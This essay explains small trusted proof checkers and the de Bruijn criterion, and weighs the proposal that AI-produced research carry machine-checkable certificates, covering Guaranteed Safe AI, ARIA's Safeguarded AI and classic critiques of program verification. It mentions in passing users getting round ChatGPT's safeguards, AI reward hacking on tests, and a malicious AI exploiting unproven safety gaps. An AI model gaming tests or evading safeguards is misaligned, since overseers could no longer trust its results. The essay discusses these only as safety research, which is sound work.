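# Small trusted checkers and the de Bruijn criterion as a model for trusting AI research

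## How a small checker makes an unread proof trustworthy

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are software in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer checks step by step. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it outputs complete proofs that a small independent program can check. Someone who doubts a theorem can then trust the small program, and a few things around it, without reading the proof or trusting the person or AI system that found it. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who designed one of the first proof assistants in the late 1960s. It is a possible model for AI research because AI systems now do a growing share of that research. If each result came with something that a small program could check, nobody would have to trust the system that produced it. The model fits best where a result is hard to find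 and easy to check, as in factoring.

### Finding and checking

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave the two factors of 2^67 − 1:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), Cole presented this to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society without speaking. He worked out the power and subtracted one, then multiplied the two factors and got the same number. He later told the mathematician E. T. Bell that the search had taken "three years of Sundays."

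In *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, Cole (1903) describes searching the first sixteen million natural numbers for a factor, relying partly on a presumption he had not proved, and finding none. He then wrote the number as a difference of two squares and used remainders to rule out candidates until very few were left. A reader can skip all of this and check the result with one multiplication, because the product would be the same even if Cole had guessed the factors or made mistakes in finding them. Édouard Lucas had already announced that his own calculations indicated a composite number, but his method does not yield the factors, so a reader had to trust his calculations or redo them.

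The general scheme needs three letters. Let s be a claim, r the result that the claim is about, and c a certificate, meaning data supplied with the result that lets a checker confirm the claim. The rule is to accept r for s only if

check(s, r, c) = true

The checker is sound if, for every s, r and c, acceptance implies that the claim is true. In Cole's case, s is "r correctly answers whether 2^67 − 1 is composite", r is "yes", and c is the pair of factors. The checker multiplies the factors, compares the product with the number, and checks that neither factor is 1. Soundness doesn't depend on how r and c were produced, so the certificate can come from luck, brute force or a buggy program.

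A sound checker never accepts a false claim, but it may reject a true one because the certificate is missing or garbled. A program that rejects everything is therefore sound, but useless. Acceptance also establishes only the stated claim. Cole's multiplication, for example, does not show that his two factors are prime.

### From tactic to kernel

A proof assistant applies this scheme to mathematics. The user writes a formal statement, which is a claim in a language precise enough for a machine to check its proof. The user then usually builds the proof with tactics, which are commands that close a goal or break it into simpler ones. Tactics can be long and complicated programs, and they construct a proof term, a single expression that records the argument. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that alone decides whether to accept a proof, then examines the term. The manual of Rocq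 (formerly Coq) describes its kernel as a type checker. Every expression in such a system has a type. For example, 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type.

Naskrecki's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* gives an example short enough to follow in full. The theorem is modus ponens, which says that if P implies Q and P holds, then Q holds. In Lean the statement is `(P → Q) → P → Q`, and two tactics prove it.

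- `intro f p` assumes the two hypotheses and names their proofs. Now f is a proof of P → Q, p is a proof of P, and the remaining goal is Q.
- `exact f p` closes the goal with f applied to p. This works because a proof of P → Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

The tactics produce the proof term `fun f p => f p`, the function that takes f and p and returns f applied to p. The kernel works out the term's type from the inside outwards. In the table, "Γ ⊢ t : A" means that t is a proof of A under the assumptions Γ, which here are f : P → Q and p : P. The rules are those of natural deduction, a standard system of logic, as Barendregt and Wiedijk list them in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*.

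| Step | What the kernel derives | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Γ ⊢ f : P → Q | Start rule: an assumption holds under itself |
| 2 | Γ ⊢ p : P | Start rule |
| 3 | Γ ⊢ f p : Q | Elimination of →, from steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | f : P → Q ⊢ fun p => f p : P → Q | Introduction of →, which discharges p |
| 5 | ⊢ fun f p => f p : (P → Q) → P → Q | Introduction of →, which discharges f |

(Binding P and Q takes two more steps like 4 and 5.) The kernel compares the type in step 5 with the statement, finds them equal and accepts the proof. If a faulty tactic had produced `fun f p => p`, which has type (P → Q) → P → P, the comparison would fail and the kernel would reject the term. This is why a bug in a tactic can, according to the Lean language reference, cause at worst a confusing error message and not a false theorem.

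Real kernels do more than apply three rules. According to *What is the kernel?*, ammkrn's online guide to writing your own Lean checker, a kernel must, among other things, handle inductive types (types such as the natural numbers, whose values are built from a few constructors), simplify expressions by computation, and decide when two expressions are equal by definition. ammkrn says an amateur could write a replacement, though it would take more than an afternoon.

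Proof finders are larger than proof checkers for a mathematical reason. No program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. But a program can always decide whether a given text proves a given statement, as Barendregt and Wiedijk stress, because the logical rules are few and each step either follows one or does not. Developers can therefore keep adding search methods indefinitely without changing the checker.

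### The de Bruijn criterion and the LCF design

A program that only announces that a theorem is true gives little reason to believe it, since many programs are faulty. Barendregt and Wiedijk credit de Bruijn with the solution of having a small program check the proof. The proof may run to several megabytes, but a mathematician or logician can inspect the checker in the usual way. Anyone still in doubt can run another checker of their own choosing. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it allows for "independent checking by a small program". Barendregt coined the term in 1997 with a slightly stricter wording, quoted in pqnelson's *On Kernel Size*, which says that the proofs should be public and that a person should be able to verify the checker by hand.

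The idea goes back to Automath, a language for writing mathematics that de Bruijn designed around 1967. According to the *aut 4.1 manual*, Automath proofs are detailed enough that a computer can feasibly check them. The manual documents a later checker for two of the Automath languages, written in C, which is the kind of independent program that the criterion requires. The original system had no automation, so its users had to supply every step. They still formalized a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's construction of the real numbers. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn treats automated checking and automated proving as separate matters, and adds that the wish to check proofs formally is much older than the computer.

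Some people use the term "de Bruijn criterion" more loosely. The Rocq manual, for example, applies it to any system with a small, clearly bounded trusted part. One important family of proof assistants has such a part but gives an outsider nothing to check.

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes how a memory shortage led the computer scientist Robin Milner to design a proof assistant that doesn't store proofs. In 1972, the proofs stored by his earlier system, Stanford LCF, kept filling the memory of a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. He made "theorem" a protected data type, with axioms as its only predefined values and inference rules as the only operations that return new ones. Every value of the type must therefore be an axiom or be derived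 from axioms by the rules. The programming language's compiler enforces this protection. Modus ponens, for example, takes five function calls: two assume P → Q and P, one combines them into Q, and two discharge the assumptions. The program keeps the resulting theorem but no record of the calls. HOL and Isabelle descend from LCF.

The LCF design doesn't store proofs, so it has no c in the scheme. The kernel constructs each theorem by sound steps, and a sceptic has to trust that kernel or rerun the whole development. Paulson considers this an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion and is impatient with people who think stored proofs are morally superior. Not storing proofs still saves a meaningful amount of memory, because proofs have grown as fast as computers have.

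Heavy computation makes it hard to keep both the stored proof and the checker small. The proof of the Four Colour Theorem that Barendregt and Wiedijk discuss checks 633 configurations and involves millions of cases. A system can record every step of such a calculation as a logical inference, which makes the proof enormous, or let the checker do the calculation, which makes the checker bigger. Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that letting the checker calculate strains the de Bruijn criterion, but defend it because the basic steps of computation are simple too.

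The mathematician Andrej Bauer raised a more practical objection in *What is a formal proof?*, a 2016 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation. Coq, as Rocq was then called, saves compiled files that supposedly contain the proof certificates, but in Bauer's experience nobody downloads them. People exchange the source files, which contain the tactics, and compile them again. The compiled files also leave out large stretches of reasoning about equality, which the checker has to reconstruct. Bauer concludes that a second, independent implementation of the kernel increases confidence, while writing out full derivations does not. In the comments, Günter Rote replied by citing Flyspeck, the project that formally verified the proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. Flyspeck had exported its proof as elementary steps in a compressed file of roughly 100 megabytes, and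 the project reported that this version ran much faster than the original scripts.

Rote's example shows that full export can be practical for a very large proof, but it does not address Bauer's point about habits. The criterion only requires that independent checking be possible, so it offers no protection if nobody does the checking. Bauer also limits his argument to people who cooperate, and says the requirements are completely different when the sender may be an adversary. How much of his objection applies to proofs by AI systems depends on whether those systems are more like cooperating people or possible adversaries.

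Paulson also wants people to be able to read the proof, whichever design is used. Neither stored proofs nor protected types require the user's script to be legible, and a mathematician who distrusts computers will see an independent checker as just more code. A legible script states its intermediate claims. It can also expose a wrong definition, because the steps then depart from the reasoning a reader expects. Many scripts are far from legible. Barendregt and Wiedijk print a Coq proof that the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits, and remark that even a specialist could not follow it without a computer. Paulson's requirement conflicts with the idea that nobody needs to read the proof, but it is justified because a kernel only confirms that the proof fits the statement, and people still have to judge the statement itself.

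### Certificates outside mathematics

Ordinary programs can produce certificates as well. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that return a witness along with each output, so that a simple checker can use the input, output and witness to confirm that the output is right. Its first example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A graph is bipartite if one can colour its points red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. A conventional program answers only yes or no. A certifying program that answers yes also returns the colouring, which the checker confirms by looking at each line once. If the answer is no, the program returns an odd cycle, a closed path with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate along the path, so after an odd number of lines the starting point would need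 both colours.

To accept an odd cycle as proof that a graph has no two-colouring, a user has to understand why an odd cycle makes one impossible. Only the algorithm's designer needs the harder fact, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, to ensure that the algorithm can always find a certificate.

A greatest common divisor can be checked in a similar way. Suppose a program returns 18 for 252 and 198. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm also returns the integers 4 and −5, and the checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 divides the left side of this equation, so it must also divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

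McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred such algorithms, and they trace their interest to a bug. In 1991 LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and Näher developed, gained a test for whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the test had wrongly classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but the implementation had a fault that took the two developers some days to find. They then adopted the principle that a program should justify its answers in a form that the user can easily check. Each justification covers only one answer and does not show that the program is correct, but a user who checks every answer does not need to know whether it is.

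Proof-carrying code uses the same arrangement for software from strangers. The sender supplies a machine-language program (r) with a proof (c) that the program obeys a safety policy (s), and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) set out to measure how small the trusted part of such a system could be. Theirs came to 2,668 lines, for a policy that a program for the Sparc processor must never execute an illegal instruction or read or write memory outside a given range.

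| Part of the trusted code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Description of the processor's instructions | 1,465 |
| Logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Parser, in C | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms, in C | 167 |
| Remaining C code | 208 |

The step that corresponds to the modus ponens table above takes 167 lines, about 6% of the trusted code. More than two thirds of that code defines what the claim means. Appel and colleagues used this checker to verify a sample proof, a large set of lemmas about Sparc programs, that fills 287,285 lines when written out in full. Type-checking it took 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz Pentium III.

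Appel and colleagues report that early web browsers that ran Java had on average one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, their 2,668 trusted lines would contain 0.9 bugs, and the Java virtual machines they cite for comparison, with 50,000 to 200,000 trusted lines, would contain between 17 and 67. Small size therefore doesn't guarantee that a checker is correct, but it lets one person read all of it. They did not try to prove their checker sound by machine, because another checker would have had to verify that proof, and they expected this to enlarge the trusted base.

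SAT solvers produce certificates on an industrial scale. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and decides whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. If the answer is yes, that choice is the certificate. A "no" is harder to support, because n variables allow 2^n choices and all of them must fail. The solver therefore writes a proof log. In its simplest form, the log is a list of clauses ending in a contradiction, and a checker can derive each clause from the earlier ones by following forced values. For example, the log for the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" has two lines.

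1. The clause "a". The checker supposes that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces b to be false, so a must be true.
2. The contradiction. With a true, the third clause forces b to be true and the fourth forces b to be false. Nothing remains to suppose, so no choice works.

The solver may have used many heuristics to decide which clauses to derive, but the checker does no searching. For a hard formula, the log that serves as the certificate can be too long for any person to read, so the checker, a short program, has to read it instead.

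### What remains in the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true. ammkrn's *Trust* reproduces Mario Carneiro's list of what is in Lean's trusted base. The list includes neither tactics nor the author of the proof. When someone has exported the proof of a Lean theorem and run it through a separate checker, the following must still be correct:

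- The logic and its axioms. Appel and colleagues show how one careless declaration can serve as a proof of every formula, including false ones, and a checker will accept whatever follows from it. Lean users can audit the axioms behind a theorem with the command `#print axioms`, which Naskrecki, in *Lecture 5 — Advanced Lean*, mentions.
- The formal statement, together with every definition that it uses directly or indirectly. A misformalization, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended claim, can have a perfectly valid proof.
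- The code of the checker. A soundness bug, a flaw that lets a checker accept a proof of something false, would undo the guarantee. With several independent checkers, a false theorem has to get past all of them.
- The compiler or interpreter behind the checker, and any libraries for such things as arithmetic on large integers. A malicious compiler could plant a flaw that is absent from the source code. The checker by Appel and colleagues compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read.
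- The operating system and the hardware.
- If nobody exports the proof, also the parts of Lean outside the kernel, such as the parser and the elaborator, which translates what the user typed into the kernel's language.
- If the theorem is about a program and someone then runs that program, also the compiler that turned it into machine code and the machine that executes it.

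## The case for making AI research produce certificates

In a 2026 interview with Superinteressante, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean in 2013, describes how people checked a proof from OpenAI. In September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, more than any referee could read. Members of the Lean community ran it through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the proof answers the original question, but they can argue about that without knowing how OpenAI's model found it.

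Mathematicians had a problem with trust before AI systems began writing proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can check every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. An AI system that produces results faster than anyone can review them makes this worse. Mathematicians can build on a paper that includes a formal proof, wherever the paper was published. People who want certificates for AI research hope to extend this benefit to programs and to claims about AI systems.

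### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers supply a quantitative guarantee of safety for AI systems that could do serious harm, because testers can miss failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, for example, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The plan has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. Without one, a developer can only prove things about outputs, such as that a program never prints a certain word. Whether an output leads to someone getting hurt depends on what happens next.
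- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, in terms that the world model supplies.
- The verifier is the part that produces a certificate that the AI system, or a particular output of it, meets the specification relative to the world model.

One of their examples is a language model that translates programs from C to Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. The specification requires the Rust program to be equivalent to the C program and free of certain kinds of security flaws. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. The plan makes no assumptions about how the language model was built, so it can remain a black box.

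In the notation of the previous section, the claim s is "r meets the specification in world model W". The certificate therefore asserts something conditional: if W describes the world correctly, r is safe in the specified sense. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in W. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system with a proof relative to the model then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

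(1 − ε)^n

For a thousand steps, this is only about 37% with an error rate of one in a thousand, and about 99% with an error rate of one in 100,000. The proof is equally valid in both cases, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each possible version of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three components have separate scales, so a 4 on one scale is not equivalent to a 4 on another.

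| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models of their own | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
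| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Logic at the top level, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that make the system fail |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Components that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
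| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with level 5 |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known measure of what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

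They consider a verifier of level 8 or higher necessary for strong guarantees. A footnote explains that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, so people don't have to be able to read the proof itself, as they can at level 10. This applies the de Bruijn criterion to AI safety, because people only need to understand the few hundred lines of human-written code that can check the proof.

Developers can also mix levels of rigour within one system. They might model a sensor very rigorously and the people around it more loosely, for instance by listing a range of things each person could do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

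One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This seems right, and it helps outsiders who want to challenge them. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That is less convincing, because an AI system could predict the world well even if nobody could extract from it a model that people can audit.

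Proponents of certificates expect them to help parties who don't trust each other, and compare them to inspections under nuclear treaties. They also think certificates would take less work over time, because a good specification and proof method can be reused for many AI systems, while thorough testing has to be repeated for each new one.

### Proof-carrying code for powerful AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make a bolder claim. They argue that proof is the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level. However intelligent an AI system becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They therefore want to build powerful AI as proof-carrying code, and they divide the work into four steps:

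1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of step 2, with AI helping them make sure nothing is missing. AI may also write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, another proof assistant, that has only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

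Finding proofs is a search problem, and proponents expect AI to be good at it because a prover can break a proof into pieces. A proof written in 40 binary symbols is one of 2^40 possible strings, or about 1.1 trillion. If a prover can guess a useful halfway point and search for two proofs of 20 symbols each, it has to consider only 2^20 + 2^20 strings, or about 2.1 million. This reduction depends on choosing the halfway point well, and proponents think language models can help with that.

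Their plan also covers hardware. Special hardware would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesizer would operate only when given a proof that the operation is safe. They also expect that the deployed programs generally won't be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. This demands much more than a proof alongside a result, and someone can accept the argument for small checkers without accepting the whole plan.

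Their argument that this is the only path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful and malicious AI may find it. But the proof for a finite machine might consist of checking every state, which could take longer than the age of the universe. Failure to find a proof is therefore not evidence of a flaw, and the theorem does not guarantee that useful systems will have proofs of manageable length.

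### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a practical attempt at this. Its £59m *Safeguarded AI* programme started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author on guaranteed safe AI, and ends in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

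In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that set aside £18m for a specialist team to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he wanted the team to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA moved the money into open-source tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity instead. Dalrymple has become a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann has taken over as programme director.

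In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Faster progress in AI has therefore made the original plan harder to carry out politically, even though it has made the technical work easier.

ARIA is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI makes it practical to verify everyday software and hardware. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. More teams can apply through a rolling call, and each can receive between £2.5m and £3.5m, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The teams have to state their assumptions about attackers, and a separate red team then attacks each verified system. The red team is a sensible addition because an attack can succeed without breaking the proof if the assumptions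 left something out.

### A research project run on this plan

A small example shows how research could work in the same way. Suppose a team wants a program that multiplies complex numbers with fewer multiplications. The usual method uses four:

(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

1. People fix the claim. They write a specification: for all real numbers a, b, c and d, the program must return ac − bd and ad + bc, and it must use at most three multiplications.
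2. An AI system searches. It can try thousands of programs by any method it likes, and nobody has to look at the failures.
3. The AI system returns a result and a certificate. The result is a program that computes p = ac, q = bd and t = (a + b)(c + d), and returns p − q and t − p − q. The certificate is a proof that these are the right numbers. Its main step expands t to ac + ad + bc + bd, and subtracting ac and bd leaves ad + bc.
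4. The checker decides. It counts the multiplications, goes through the proof and accepts the program. If the program had returned t − p instead, an extra bd would have remained and no proof could have passed.

The team could have tested the program on sample numbers instead. But an AI system rewarded for passing tests may find a program that passes them and does the wrong thing on other inputs, a failure known as reward hacking. Dalrymple told ARIA that a trusted kernel is much harder to cheat, because the proof has to cover all cases.

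With a certificate, nobody has to audit the search or the AI system that did it, or read the proof to find out whether it is correct. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes de Bruijn's 1991 remark that referees could then concentrate on whether a paper is interesting and new. People may not even need to understand the proof. In a June 2026 talk about Lean, Sebastian Ullrich, who co-founded with de Moura the organization that develops it, described how a team verified and simplified a difficult proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze without fully understanding it.

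Choosing the question and writing the specification remain human work. The specification in the example is about exact real numbers, but computers round, and subtracting p and q from t can then lose accuracy. A program that meets the specification could therefore still be worse in practice. The new method also replaces one multiplication with three additions, and someone has to measure whether that saves time on the hardware being used. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the search for proofs, and ARIA spends part of its money on tools that help people audit both. A kernel that rejects bad proofs still can't detect bad advice about what to specify. Ammann lists as an open question how much help people can get from AI systems whose reliability is uncertain.

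People also have to decide whether a result is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, a former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but uninteresting. An AI system could produce an unlimited number of certified results like this.

### The falling cost of proof

Researchers could have worked this way decades ago, but formal proofs were too expensive and slow to produce. De Moura told Superinteressante that when he was at Microsoft, proving that a program had no bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography. Mathematics was slow to formalize. Bernstein quotes a 2008 estimate by the mathematician Thomas Hales that one printed page of a textbook took a week. At that rate, the 255-page proof of the odd order theorem, a landmark result in algebra, would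 have taken one person about five years.

Bernstein thinks this reputation is out of date. He wrote computer-checked proofs for four of his own papers, and each took him a few weeks, although he was a beginner when he started. The rest of the work on the four papers took at least a year in total. If "a few weeks" means three, checking added a bit less than a quarter to the time. Length was a poor guide to effort. One proof has 2,150 lines and another has 9,951, yet each took a few weeks.

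He did not write checked proofs for two other papers. Proof assistants lacked some of the background mathematics, and he estimates that adding it would take a few months per paper. He warns against extrapolating from a handful of cases. His hypothesis is about ordinary proof-checking software, so his figures don't measure what AI contributes. But they suggest that checked proofs were already practical for some authors when the necessary library existed.

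The evidence on AI is more recent. Ullrich's talk on Lean included a project by the computer scientist Ilya Sergey, who formalized and verified the component of the programming language Move that checks how programs share access to data. The proofs fill 39,000 lines. With Anthropic's Claude doing much of the routine work, the project took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, a speedup of roughly four to five times. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, one of which took two days. De Moura gives a more dramatic example from Kevin Buzzard's five-year project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In April 2026, Buzzard laughed at the suggestion that AI would help. According to de Moura, AI completed the formalization a few months later in 11 days.

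These are single cases from people who develop or promote Lean, and the five to six months is an estimate of something that never happened. The figures also count days and leave out the cost of the AI computation. Even so, a saving of this size would change which results are worth proving. If verifying a program used to cost ten times as much as writing it, and AI cuts that cost to a fifth, the proof still costs twice as much as the program did. Many research teams could afford that for an important result but not for every script. AI has also made programs cheaper to write, so the cost of a proof may fall more slowly relative to the cost of the program than in absolute terms. Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library, says the team there already verifies code faster than it can write it.

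## The case against, and the case for certifying only some parts

Some critics think that a proof about a program establishes the wrong thing, no matter how easy it is to produce. Others would accept certificates for some parts of research and rely on measurement and judgment for the rest. The critics' main arguments date from the 1970s and 1980s, when computer scientists and philosophers quarrelled over program verification, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification.

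### Belief as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argue that verification cannot make anyone more confident in a program. Their argument has three premises:

1. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, and the written proof is only one step in it.
2. The process works only on proofs that people want to read, discuss and reuse.
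3. Nobody wants to do this with the verification of a program, because it is long and tedious.

A mathematician who finds a proof tells colleagues, and writes it up if they believe it. Referees read it, then a wider audience. Readers put the proof in their own words, generalize the theorem, use it in other proofs and connect it to other fields. A theorem that survives all this is probably true, but the written proof alone is weak evidence. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture that stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake.

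Program verifications get no such attention. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and, some hours later, gets back a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will ever read the 20,000 lines, so believing the message takes blind faith.

The de Bruijn criterion answers much of this. A kernel checks the 20,000 lines, and people can apply the social process to the kernel instead, by reading it, arguing about it, writing rival versions and using it on thousands of other proofs. The story about the topologists also supports using kernels. If both groups had written formal proofs from the same definitions and axioms, a sound kernel would have rejected at least one of them. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that the message would never read "VERIFIED" for a real program, since any large human artifact is imperfect,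 but Microsoft's verified cryptographic code is a counterexample.

Their other objections hold up better today. The requirement for a program starts out informal, while the program is formal, so somebody has to connect the two with an informal step, which no proof covers. A reader's letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, which the same journal printed in November 1979, separates coding errors from errors in the specification, and a proof can rule out only the coding errors.

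A proof that a program matches its specification gives little assurance unless the two were developed independently. In practice, when a program fails, developers revise it with the specification in mind, or revise the specification with the program in mind, and the two can end up sharing a mistake. The same could happen if an AI system writes both, which is a good reason for people to keep control of the specification.

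De Millo and colleagues accept proofs of small algorithms but deny that these add up to a proof of a large system. An algorithm's specification is short and can stay the same for centuries, while a working system's specification can be about as long as the system itself and change every day. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Changing a single line of code can also invalidate a verification. This is a serious problem for research code, which people constantly rewrite, although AI may make it easy enough to prove a program again after each change.

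They also warn of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every program.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who had replied to De Millo and colleagues in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that they had made some excellent observations but framed the debate badly. In his view, they offered a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

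### Programs as physical processes

The philosopher James Fetzer raises a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988), where he argues that the idea of verifying programs rests on an ambiguity. Algorithms are logical structures that people can prove things about, but programs are causal models of those structures, because a running program is a physical process in a machine. People can only learn what a physical process does by observing it, which never provides the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

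Suppose someone proves that a routine returns 4 when given 2 and 2. The proof assumes that the processor's "add" instruction adds correctly. If the chip has a faulty circuit, the routine may return 5, even though the proof contains no mistake. Kernels have the same problem because they also run on physical machines, where a memory fault could produce the message that a proof has been accepted.

*Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had printed the article, accuses Fetzer of misrepresenting the goal of verification, which was never an absolute guarantee. On this view, a proof supports the conditional claim that the program meets its specification if the machine behaves as described. Appel and colleagues' description of the Sparc processor is a condition of this kind. Engineers can test such a description separately and then reuse it for every program that runs on the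 processor. Anyone worried about random faults in the hardware that runs a kernel can check the proof again on another machine.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, offers a short refutation of Fetzer. Every program on every physical machine meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", such as "the program either stops or doesn't stop", and the proof takes one step. Verifying a real program is therefore possible, but the argument works only because the specification rules nothing out. Proving that a machine will not do a particular thing requires an assumption about the machine, as Fetzer argued.

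The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. In a heated online exchange, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. He is right that a proof cannot establish what hardware will do. This limit matters little for most research, because mistakes in reasoning and code are far more common than errors in processor arithmetic.

### The model between the program and the world

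A program proven correct can still do harm, even on a machine that runs it perfectly. In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that people could not sleep more easily even if someone proved correct the programs that would launch missiles automatically on warning of an attack. He had in mind a 1960 incident, recounted in Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), in which the American early-warning system misidentified the rising moon as a massive missile attack.

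Smith's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To write a program or a specification, people need a model of the world, which picks out some objects and properties and ignores the rest.
2. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with the specification. Both rely on the model.
3. The program acts on the world itself, including everything that the model ignores.
4. A proof that stays inside the model cannot show that the model fits the world.

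A program proven correct may still do something nobody intended. Suppose the designers of a missile warning system assume that only missiles, aircraft and satellites return strong radar echoes. They specify an alarm for every strong echo that comes from neither an aircraft nor a satellite. When the moon rises, the program sounds the alarm, as specified. A proof could not have revealed the omission, because the prover would have worked from the same incomplete list of echo sources.

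This objection is weak against claims about abstract objects. The previous section's claim that a program multiplies exact complex numbers with three multiplications is about numbers, and it leaves out nothing that could make it false. The objection is much stronger against claims about how an AI system will affect people. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI can reply that testers also rely on assumptions about the world, and that testers who had forgotten the moon would not have tested for it. But running the system did expose the mistake, which is a good reason to keep measuring after the proof is finished.

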